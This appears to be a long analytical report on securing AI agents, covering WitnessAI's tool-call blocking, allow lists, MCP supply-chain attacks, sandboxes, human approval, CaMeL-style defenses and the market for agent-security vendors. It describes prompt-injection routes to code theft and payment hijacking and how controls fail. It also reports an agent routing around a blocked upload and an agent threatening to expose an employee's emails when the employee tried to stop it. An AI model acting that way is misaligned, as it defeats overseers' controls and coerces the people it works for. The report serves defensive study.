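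OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people learned to live with by using their computers responsibly. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", doubts that people ever learned to do this. He thinks the fight against viruses has gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what programs can do.

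## Blocking tool calls: approved lists and their alternatives

Agents can do damage without a malicious prompt, like the assistant that removed a customer from a gym's waiting list, so even a filter that caught every such prompt would leave a company exposed. To prevent this damage, the company has to block the action itself, which WitnessAI's January release could not do. WitnessAI acknowledged in June 2026 that a security team using it could identify the agent, the tool and the person behind a call but "still cannot stop the call before it lands".

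In January, the company had promised to block attacks and malicious prompts before they reach the agent. The two statements are compatible because the January promise covers prompts sent to the model, while the other statement covers tool calls the model makes. In the bug-fixing session, a filter might have caught the planted text in issue 214 before it reached the model. If the filter missed it and the model then asked for a file from a private repository, WitnessAI would have recorded the call while the server carried it out.

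Readers of the January announcement could easily have missed the difference. Graves described the product under the headings "Observe", "Control" and "Protect", and the passage on control was mostly about linking actions to people and logging them. For five months, WitnessAI's "control" over agents mainly consisted of identifying who was responsible for an action after it happened.

### How Agentic Control refuses a call

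On 17 June 2026, WitnessAI released Agentic Control, which can block tool calls. WitnessAI gives the example of a developer whose coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, connects to an MCP server that nobody on the security team has reviewed. The server offers read access to the employer's source code and write access to its production pipeline, the automated system that tests new code and releases it to customers. The developer already has permission to use both, so the employer's other security tools don't flag anything. But an agent that misunderstood a request, or followed an instruction planted in a bug report, could release broken or malicious code to every customer.

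WitnessAI first finds the server from the tool lists in the agent's traffic. A new part of the product, the MCP Catalog, then scores the server's tools against "OWASP and CVE risk classes". OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, including some specific to AI agents. One is tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. CVE is a public catalog of individual flaws in particular products, such as CVE-2025-53107 in the program git-mcp-server.

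These scores help most with popular public servers. WitnessAI said in its press release that the catalog covers "known tools", which may not include a server a colleague wrote last month. A clean record can also mean nobody has looked for flaws. In the pipeline example, the security team would learn more from checking what the server can do, since write access to production is a good reason for caution whatever the score.

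The team then puts the servers and tools it approves on an allow list, and WitnessAI blocks calls to anything else before the tool runs. Suppose the team approves the server's tool for reading code but not its tool for releasing code. The developer asks the agent why last night's release failed. The agent reads the code, then calls the release tool to retry the release. WitnessAI blocks the call and records the user, the agent, the tool and the rule that applied. The company says that the same rule applies if the agent switches to another provider's model, and that an administrator can't quietly reverse an organization-wide ban.

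The developer sees a standard refusal that doesn't reveal which rule applied, so that attackers can't work out the rules by trial and error. This also makes it harder for an honest developer to know what to ask the security team for. The message also doesn't show whether the company objects to the goal or only to that tool, so the model may look for another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside Anthropic in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

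WitnessAI doesn't explain exactly where it intercepts a call. Its proxy could remove the call from the model's response before the response reaches the laptop, which would work even for tools on the laptop. It could also stop the request on its way to a remote MCP server. WitnessAI's *What is an MCP gateway?* (2026) describes this second arrangement in general terms. A gateway between the agents and the servers hides unapproved servers from the model by leaving them out of the tool list, then checks each call. MuleSoft's *MCP Global Access Policy* documents a competing gateway that answers a forbidden call with an error message instead of cutting the connection, so the agent can continue its task.

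The same WitnessAI article recommends separate rules for each tool and role. For example, a junior developer's agent might be allowed to create and merge pull requests but not delete a repository. The June announcement mentions only one organization-wide list. If Agentic Control has no separate rules for roles, a company that approves the release tool for its three release engineers also approves it for every other agent whose user has access.

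### What an allow list can't decide

For a tool that no agent should ever use, an allow list is clearly better than a filter. A filter can only give a probability, while the release tool is either on the list or not, and no clever wording in a bug report can change that.

Most tools can be used honestly or dishonestly, though. The theft in the bug-fixing session needed only tools for reading an issue, reading a file and opening a pull request. A coding agent can hardly work without these tools, and a company that approves all three allows every step of the theft.

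*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a related problem called within-tool hijacking. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a planted message replaces the recipient's account with the attacker's. The agent calls the correct payment tool with the right amount, so a list of approved tools doesn't block the payment.

Tools that run commands are even harder to control. If the company lets the agent use a terminal, the agent could write a short script that uses the developer's saved password to contact the production pipeline directly, without calling the forbidden release tool. People often grant this much freedom without meaning to. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking them first. Many of these rules covered a whole programming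 language, such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

WitnessAI accepts part of this criticism. "Static allow/deny patterns break down once agents start chaining tools," WitnessAI wrote in September, recommending policies that take intent into account. But judging intent requires a classifier, so decisions about those calls again depend on a probability. It makes sense to use the list for tools that are always off-limits and a classifier for the rest, provided that customers don't expect the classifier to be as reliable as the list.

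The list also covers only calls that pass through WitnessAI's proxy. WitnessAI's June blog post said customers could enforce the list "against every agent", while the press release used the phrase "approved agentic environments". The press release is more accurate, since Copilot agents, for example, make their calls inside Microsoft's systems. A customer can block AI traffic that avoids the proxy, but this doesn't help with work that never crosses the customer's network.

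### When an approved server turns harmful

In 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The first 15 versions worked properly. The next one, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added a line that secretly copied every email to an address the publisher controlled. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm.

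Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in active use, so the true number could be very different. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages.

A careful reviewer might have kept postmark-mcp off an allow list by noticing that Postmark hadn't published it. But once a company had approved the package, the list would not have protected it against the new version, because the model wrote the same call as before and the server added the hidden recipient afterward. A risk score based on known flaws would also have missed it, since Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) gives no CVE number for it.

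The list would have been more useful after the discovery. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but it stayed on computers where people had already installed it. A company with an allow list could have stopped its agents from calling the server by deleting one entry, at least where their traffic went through the proxy.

Some servers change in ways that are easier to detect, such as rewriting a tool's description to include instructions for the model. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, notes that applications don't alert their users when this happens. Gentyala (2026), in *The Agentic Trust Deficit*, recommends taking a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved tool definition and requiring new approval if the definition changes. WitnessAI already records the tool definitions it finds, so it could do this, but its June announcement doesn't mention such a check.

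Approving tools by name is riskier. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* explains that its allow lists match tools by name pattern because MCP tools have no fixed identifiers. If a company approves every tool whose name begins with "read", the server's owner can later add a tool called "read_and_forward", and the list will allow it.

Such changes are hard to track through public records. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. It points out that the public registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check how a tool was described last month. Companies also can't safely check only the servers that have changed before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that this approach misses too many changes to other servers.

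*ProbeID* (2026) tested whether repeated checks of a tool's behavior would work better. It sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks and compared the answers. From day 22 onward, seven tools consistently gave different answers, although every server still reported the same version number. One of the seven reported the current weather, so a changed answer isn't always a threat. When *ProbeID* simulated servers that turned malicious after approval, its checks cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The checks might still have missed postmark-mcp, which reported success as usual while it copied the email.

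### Narrower permissions and sandboxes

A company can also restrict what an approved tool may do. A sample policy from Microsoft lets an agent query a database at most 10 times a minute and rejects any query that contains the command DROP, DELETE, TRUNCATE or ALTER. The policy also blocks every tool it doesn't list.

These rules would stop an agent from deleting the customer table, but they would allow a query that used the UPDATE command to set every invoice to zero, or one that read every customer's address. They would also block a harmless search for invoices marked "delete". Giving the agent a read-only database account limited to the tables it needs would be safer because the database would enforce the limit. But an agent that can only read invoices can't cancel a duplicate, so somebody has to do that by hand or grant wider access.

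ToolFence tries to set limits for each task. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate language model turns the user's request into exact permissions. For a request to pay $100 to BillPay, it would authorize just one payment of $100 to BillPay. Ordinary software then checks each call and blocks a payment to anyone else or a second payment to BillPay. If the agent needs a permission the first model didn't include, another model decides whether to allow it. This makes the system more flexible, but the reviewing model can make mistakes.

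A sandbox is an isolated environment where programs, including agents, can reach only the files and network addresses that someone has made available. A sandbox containing only the public repository would protect the other files on the developer's laptop, even from a malicious local server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

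Every opening also weakens the protection. The agent has to reach GitHub to read issue 214, and it could use the same connection to publish stolen code. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the hidden copies left through the email service the server needed. Companies can combine sandboxes with approval rules. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes rules that approve servers, restrict those running directly on the user's computer and require a person's consent for certain calls.

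### Asking a person first

The simplest safeguard is to show the user each action and wait for approval. WitnessAI recommends such "human approval gates" alongside its own software. These gates work only if people read what they approve, and there is now a lot of evidence that people often don't.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

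Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default on most of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also worked in a special test environment and might have been more careful with their own code. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people were getting tired of clicking. However, the classifier let through 11% of the commands, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the release in WitnessAI's example.

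In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the code they review later.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

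Some products try to learn from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Software that learned from a tired developer's approvals would give the agent more freedom when the developer had stopped checking.

Asking users to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes did things nobody had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on each action individually. The group chose "ask"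 for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent requested them.

WitnessAI's list avoids some of these problems because a security team makes the decision once, without the pressure of the developer's deadline. But the team could also tire of reviewing tools. *Same Name, Different Server* extracted about 69,000 tool declarations from about 4,200 code repositories. A busy team might start approving whole servers instead of individual tools, which would approve the release tool along with the tool for reading code.

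People do pay attention to some requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Human approval would probably work better if a company asked for it rarely, for actions that are hard to undo, and explained the consequences in plain language.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces an alternative called CaMeL, which stops outside text from adding steps to the agent's plan. It does not rely on recognizing attacks.

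CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and it writes a short program to do the task. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. Suppose the developer asks for a summary of issue 214 to be sent to Maria. The program might look like this:

```python
issue = read_issue(214)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this bug report.", issue)
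send_message(to="maria@example.com", text=summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before the agent opens the issue. If the issue contains an instruction to search the private repositories, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't search anything. The attacker could still make the summary false, but couldn't add a step or change the recipient.

The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a policy can then forbid the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. A similar policy could keep code from a private repository out of a public pull request, even if the tool for opening pull requests was on the company's allow list.

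The disadvantage is that the agent has to plan before it has looked at any data. To fix a bug, a developer reads the report, opens a file, and often discovers that the fault is somewhere else. CaMeL's program can handle this only if the privileged model wrote code for it in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most task failures in their tests had this cause.

Researchers often test such defenses on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with 35 attacker goals. Li and colleagues compared several defenses on it using the model Qwen3-max, and also used AgentLAB, which tests attacks that unfold over many steps.

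| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor, a filter on outside text | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| Tool filter, which picks the allowed tools for each task | 48.3% | 1.5% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Its runtime overhead in a sample of runs was about 13 times, compared with 1.6 times for ToolFence. ToolFence is Li and colleagues' own system, so its good results need independent confirmation. The tool filter is the closest in the table to an allow list, but it is much stricter than a company-wide list because it leaves the agent only the tools that one task seems to need. The last column shows that none of these defenses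 is reliable against longer attacks.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more favorable account of CaMeL, reporting that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". The choice of model may explain much of the difference, because CaMeL depends on the privileged model writing a good plan, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL tends to reduce task performance less with stronger models.

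Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness in CaMeL when agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database. CaMeL protects each agent separately, and these two agents ignore the instruction. But the coordinating agent then includes the summary in its request to a messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and emails the applicants' data to an outsider.

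Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the improvement. Without any defense, only 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

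On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that the stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, completed by an average of 13.4 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by slightly more. A company using either model would complete fewer tasks in order to prevent attacks that rarely worked in this test. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and real attackers can adapt theirs.

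A company can use CaMeL only in agents it builds itself, such as the finance department's agent B. WitnessAI couldn't add it to Claude Code or Copilot from a proxy, but an allow list can work with agents a company buys. CaMeL also wouldn't have prevented the postmark-mcp theft, because its program would have called the email tool with the correct recipient and the server would then have added the hidden one.

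## Why investors fund agent security, and whether independent vendors can last

No single method stops every attack on an agent, so companies are likely to buy several kinds of protection. Investors have backed startups that hope to sell them. According to Axios, the data company PitchBook estimated that "agentic cybersecurity" companies raised nearly $250 million in 2025, up to 15 December, in almost two dozen deals, an average of roughly $11 million each. WitnessAI's $58 million, announced a month later, equals about 23% of that total.

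### How big the market is

PitchBook's category is narrow. Saviynt, which manages who and what can log in to a company's systems, raised $700 million in December 2025, according to a table of startups from Software Strategies Blog (2026). That round was nearly three times PitchBook's total, so PitchBook can't have counted it. The same table lists $100 million for Noma Security, which secures agents, and $130 million for 7AI, which builds agents that do the work of security staff. If PitchBook had counted both, only about $20 million would remain for the other twenty or so deals, so it probably left out at least one of them.

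Broader definitions give much larger numbers. Software Strategies Blog put funding for startups building "agentic AI defenses" at $3.6 billion in March 2026. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) reports that investors put $7.5 billion into cybersecurity companies in the first half of 2026, with 40% of it, about $3 billion, going to "AI security". But a third of that $3 billion went to Cyera, which mainly protects companies' data. Another $565 million went to Tenex, Armadin and Kai, which mainly use AI to defend ordinary computer systems.

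There seems to be no public total for 2026 funding under PitchBook's narrow definition. In September, PitchBook listed 67 agent security startups. Adding up some of the larger announced rounds gives a minimum figure.

| Company | Month in 2026 | Sum | Stage | Valuation, where known | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WitnessAI | January | $58 million | "Strategic" | – | Monitors and filters employees' AI use and agents |
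| JetStream | March | $34 million | Seed | – | Maps agents, their data and the people behind them |
| Geordie AI | May | $30 million | Series A | About $180 million | Finds agents and limits their behavior |
| Straiker | June | $64 million | Series A | – | Finds, tests and protects agents |
| Onyx | July | $113 million | Series B | About $640 million | Inspects agents' actions and blocks bad ones |
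| Zenity | August | $125 million | Series C | – | Secures agents while they run |
| HiddenLayer | September | $100 million | Series B | – | Protects AI systems, including coding agents |
| AIR Security | September | $50 million | Announced at launch | – | Checks plug-ins and MCP servers |
| Rein Security | October | $25 million | – | – | Secures agents |
| Harmonic Security | October | $50 million | Series B | – | Oversees employees' AI use and agents |

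These ten rounds total $649 million, about 2.6 times PitchBook's figure for 2025. Even without WitnessAI, JetStream and Harmonic, which also monitor employees' use of chatbots, the total is $507 million. WitnessAI's January round looked large at the time, but it is now closer to the middle because four of the other companies have raised more in a single round.

The products are also hard to tell apart. *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes software that finds a company's agents, inspects every action before it takes effect and blocks the bad ones. JetStream's software traces which agents are running, what data they use and who is behind each action, according to *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI's governance gap* (Nolan, 2026). *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend,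 2026) reports that AIR's firewall checks MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. WitnessAI makes most of the same promises. In September, PitchBook reported that security chiefs had more money than ever, but also "more lookalikes, and less clarity on what to buy".

Some differences between the vendors are real. HiddenLayer will spend its money on protecting coding agents while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Straiker also tests agents for weaknesses, which a proxy like WitnessAI's doesn't do (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). Rein Security is one of the smaller specialists (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). Harmonic's origins are the closest to WitnessAI's, since both started with employees' chatbots. It has more than 100 corporate customers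 and over 90 staff, which makes it about the same size as WitnessAI (Lagonsin, 2026, *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B*).

### Evidence that companies will buy

Companies need agent security only if they use agents. Axios cited a McKinsey study in which about one in four respondents said their organizations were meaningfully scaling up agentic AI. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* reports a survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 24% of organizations were running agents in production and 50% were running pilots. McKinsey and Forrester don't make security software, but both sell advice about AI.

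The two surveys support the investors' main assumption, because three in four organizations were at least trying agents and many of the pilots could become full deployments. But a company with agents "in production" could have one that sorts support emails or ten thousand that can change customer records, and only the second kind of company clearly needs a product like WitnessAI's. Both surveys date from around the time of WitnessAI's round, so they probably understate how many companies use agents now.

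Much of the newer evidence comes from companies that stand to gain from spending on agent security. The security company Darktrace reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 92% of security leaders were concerned about employees' use of AI agents, but this doesn't show that any of them had set money aside to address it. Notable Capital, which invests in cybersecurity startups, and the bank Morgan Stanley surveyed the security chiefs of more than 100 large companies. Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)* describes the result as an urgent lag in securing agents, which would support the case for Notable's investments.

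Vendors' customer numbers are somewhat better evidence, because they describe installed software. Onyx says it secures more than 1.1 million agents. *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be 'air traffic control'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Geordie has about 30 customers, and that one of them, the biotech company Owkin, discovered it had three times as many agents as it had thought. Another startup told Forrester that a customer had found more than 600 unknown agents. Vendors pick their most striking cases, but these fit what many security teams already suspect.

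In the third quarter of 2026, AI security accounted for more than one in three of cybersecurity's seed deals, the first investments in new companies, and most of those startups secure agents (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). The total number of seed deals fell slightly that quarter, as it had in the second (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands*), so part of this money has probably moved from other kinds of security. The figures come from DataTribe, which itself invests in young cybersecurity companies.

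Fear of what agents might do has also helped attract investment. *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026) recounts a story from Barmak Meftah, a partner at Ballistic Ventures and a director of WitnessAI. Meftah, who has a financial interest in companies taking such stories seriously, said an agent had searched an employee's inbox and threatened to reveal inappropriate emails after the employee tried to stop it from doing something.

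OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 22 July, PitchBook described a race among venture investors to fund defenses. Onyx announced its funding round on 30 July, and Zenity announced its own on 3 August. Investors usually take weeks or months to negotiate deals of this size, so the attack probably didn't cause either one, but it must have made the startups' products easier to sell.

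### Large companies buy the startups

An independent vendor can lose its market position to a rival whose product is no better, because a larger company can buy the rival and sell its product to many more customers. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. All three startups protected AI models and applications.

Acquisitions picked up in 2026. Momentum Cyber counted 29 purchases of AI security companies in the first half of the year. The table shows prices for some of the purchases most relevant to agents or to employees' use of AI. These are the bank's figures and may differ from those in the buyers' accounts.

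| Date in 2026 | Startup | Buyer | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | SGNL | CrowdStrike | $740 million | Control over what people and AI agents can access |
| 13 January | Seraphic | CrowdStrike | $420 million | Security inside the web browser |
| 3 February | AllTrue.ai | Varonis | $126 million | Oversight of companies' AI systems |
| 17 February | Koi | Palo Alto Networks | $400 million | Protection from harmful agents and add-ons on devices |
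| 4 May | Astrix | Cisco | $400 million | Control of agents' and other programs' accounts |
| 12 May | LayerX | Akamai | $205 million | Control of employees' AI use in the browser |
| 15 June | Entro | SailPoint | $200 million | Control of agents' and machines' credentials |

The buyers spent about $2.5 billion on these seven companies, nearly four times what the ten startups in the earlier table raised. In July, Cyera agreed to buy Oasis Security for $1 billion, and two days later the login company Okta said it would buy Permiso. According to Zorz, both buyers wanted security for AI agents.

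The table makes selling a startup look more lucrative than it usually is. Only 36 of the 219 cybersecurity acquisitions in the first half of 2026 had a disclosed price, and the median of those prices was $90 million. Buyers and sellers have little reason to publicize a small price, so the median for all 219 was probably lower. Momentum Cyber predicts more very large deals before the end of the year, but it also advises companies on sales and could earn fees from such deals.

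Several of the startups address problems that WitnessAI's proxy handles badly. Koi discovered the postmark-mcp theft, in which an approved server began copying emails. Its software can inspect add-ons on the device. LayerX competes with WitnessAI's older business of watching what employees type into chatbots. Astrix and Entro deal with the accounts and keys that agents use, which matter even when an agent's traffic never crosses the customer's network.

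### Security companies add the feature

A large security company can also build agent protection and add it to a product its customers already use. CrowdStrike, for example, has software on many companies' laptops and servers. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, a directory page updated on 23 November 2026, lists CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, which finds unapproved agents, enforces rules and stops agents that misbehave. A customer that already runs CrowdStrike's software can try Falcon Guardian without letting another company decrypt its traffic.

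Palo Alto Networks launched Prisma AIRS, a set of protections for AI applications and agents, in April 2025. The company has far more money to spend than any of the startups. Software Strategies Blog puts the company's spending on three acquisitions at $29 billion, 500 times the size of WitnessAI's January round.

On 28 October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, a free rule language and program for detecting multi-step attacks in the record of an agent's actions. Cisco says it already uses Quarry in its own product, AI Defense. WitnessAI acknowledged in September that fixed lists of approved tools fail when agents chain tools together, and engineers can now get free software aimed at that problem.

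Free software is already common in the part of the market that WitnessAI entered in June. Of the 14 MCP gateways and scanners in Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026), 11 were open source or had an open-source edition. A company still has to install the software, write the rules and keep it running, and many would rather pay someone else to do it. But a vendor can't charge much for basic blocking of unapproved tools if a competent engineer can set it up in a week.

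WitnessAI also depends on some of its competitors. Its proxy can receive traffic from Palo Alto Networks' gateway, and customers can use CrowdStrike's software to install WitnessAI's software on remote laptops. Neither company would gain much by breaking these connections, since the customers it shares with WitnessAI would complain. But either could offer its own AI protection at a discount when a contract comes up for renewal.

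### Model makers and cloud providers build it in

The companies that supply agents can also supply the controls for them. Kahn names Microsoft's Agent 365, ServiceNow's AI Control Tower and the governance features in OpenAI's Frontier platform as competitors to Geordie, and they also compete with WitnessAI. Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025, two months before WitnessAI's round. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a security center for companies that use Claude.

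These suppliers can record everything their own agents do, including work that never reaches WitnessAI's proxy. They can also block a tool call before it leaves the service, which no outside proxy can do.

Cloud providers can see custom agents in a similar way. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $32 billion for Wiz, which checks companies' cloud accounts for weaknesses and in 2023 began listing the AI services in them. If the finance department starts agent B on a rented server without telling the security team, Wiz can find it by inspecting the cloud account, but WitnessAI's proxy probably won't.

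### The argument for an independent layer

Large companies rarely use only one supplier's agents. Their programmers might use Claude Code while the sales team uses agents inside Salesforce and everyone else uses Copilot. If the security team wants to stop all these agents from changing customers' bank details, it has to write that rule in three systems, each with its own settings and gaps. WitnessAI and its rivals offer to let the team write the rule once. Caccia told Axios that employees' use of AI, customer chatbots and agents would "bleed together" into one problem, so WitnessAI built one product for all of it.

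Henry Comfort, Geordie's chief executive, makes the same case in Kahn's article. He says AI suppliers are making it harder to connect their agents to other companies' data and tools because they want to keep more of the business for themselves. Such a supplier has little reason to build good controls for a competitor's agents. Comfort wants Geordie to be "the Switzerland of the future when it comes to agents".

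A supplier that monitors its own product also has a conflict of interest. If a Copilot agent leaks a customer list, the main evidence may be records kept by Microsoft, which has a reputation to protect. An outside vendor can record the incident without that conflict, but only in the traffic it can read.

This argument is much stronger against Microsoft and OpenAI than against Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. Like the startups, those two security companies don't sell a leading AI model, so they can offer one set of rules for agents from any vendor, and a buyer who wants a neutral supplier can choose one of them instead.

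Some customers still buy from startups because a small company can adapt faster when agents change every few months. Zenity, whose August round SoftBank backed, is an encouraging example. In Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), SoftBank Corp.'s security chief, Tadashi Iida, said Zenity's software gives SoftBank Corp. the visibility it needs to use agents across the company. That endorsement comes from a business linked to an investor, but it is more than SMBC has said about WitnessAI. The research firm Gartner also named Zenity the company to beat in governing AI agents.

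### The argument against

Security teams already manage a lot of software, and each new supplier adds a contract, a security review and another screen to watch. According to data from the research firm Morningstar in PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025), the number of security suppliers that companies used fell from 16 to 12 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of tools rose from 60 to 79. Companies therefore went from about four tools per supplier to between six and seven.

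A startup with one good tool is therefore competing against suppliers that can add a similar tool to an existing contract. The data end before the agent security market began, so they can't show whether buyers will make an exception for it. Twelve suppliers is still a lot, which leaves room for a specialist whose product is clearly better, though a product's superiority is hard to demonstrate without independent tests.

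Forrester thinks most of the ten finalists in the 2026 startup contest at the RSA security conference, which Geordie won, are unlikely to mature as independent platforms. It argues that they solve narrow problems that fit naturally into existing security and cloud products. WitnessAI was not a finalist, and its product is broader than some of theirs, but the same reasoning applies to much of what it sells.

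Comfort thinks the main threat to Geordie is that established companies will eventually use their "distribution advantage", meaning their existing contracts and sales staff. Jared Phipps, a founder of JetStream, was more dismissive when Nolan raised competition from cloud providers and AI companies. He replied that everybody should focus on governance because everybody has risk. That explains why customers might want such a product, but not why they would buy it from JetStream.

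Two of JetStream's investors, George Kurtz and Assaf Rappaport, run CrowdStrike and Wiz, the kind of companies that buy startups like JetStream. That gives them reason to consider a sale, though they may simply expect to make money on their investment.

### What happens to startups like these

Many agent security vendors have already been sold. In late October 2026, 23 of the 83 tools in Agent Security Index's directory had an acquisition record, and 14 of those records began in 2026. By 20 November, the directory had 102 tools, and 28 of them had a new owner or belonged to a larger company, according to its home page.

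A product can stay on the market after its maker is acquired. Check Point still sells Lakera Guard, a filter for prompt injection, as Check Point AI Guardrails, and a customer may get better support from Check Point than from a startup with an uncertain future. But the new owner can also raise the price, bundle the product into a larger package or stop improving the parts that work with competitors' equipment. That last risk would matter to WitnessAI's customers because WitnessAI's product has to work with gateways from several companies.

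A few startups grow large enough to buy others. Investors valued Cyera at $12 billion in June 2026, and it raised another $400 million in September, according to *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026). It has bought smaller companies with both cash and shares. Netskope, whose gateway can send traffic to WitnessAI, went public in September 2025. PitchBook called such listings increasingly rare in cybersecurity, so few investors in agent security can count on one.

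A sale can be a very good result for investors, depending on the price they paid. If Geordie sold for $400 million, the price of both Koi and Astrix, that would be about 2.2 times its May valuation. The same price would be well below Onyx's $640 million valuation. To make even a modest profit, Onyx's newest investors need the company to sell for closer to SGNL's $740 million or keep growing on its own.

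If WitnessAI was valued at $270 million, a rough estimate based on Promptfoo's price, a sale for $400 million would make the new investors' shares worth about 1.5 times what they paid. At LayerX's price of $205 million, the shares would be worth less than they cost, although venture investors often negotiate a right to get their money back before the founders and employees receive anything.

Newer startups will find it harder to raise money. According to Zorz, DataTribe now expects a startup to have about $3 million in annual recurring revenue before a strong Series A, up from about $1 million a few years ago. The number of seed-funded companies is growing, but the number of Series A rounds has stayed about the same since early 2025. Many of the new companies sell protection for agents, and a good number of them will probably run short of money and look for a buyer. Larger vendors will then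 be able to buy their technology and hire their engineers cheaply. WitnessAI has already raised its money, so it could be one of the buyers.
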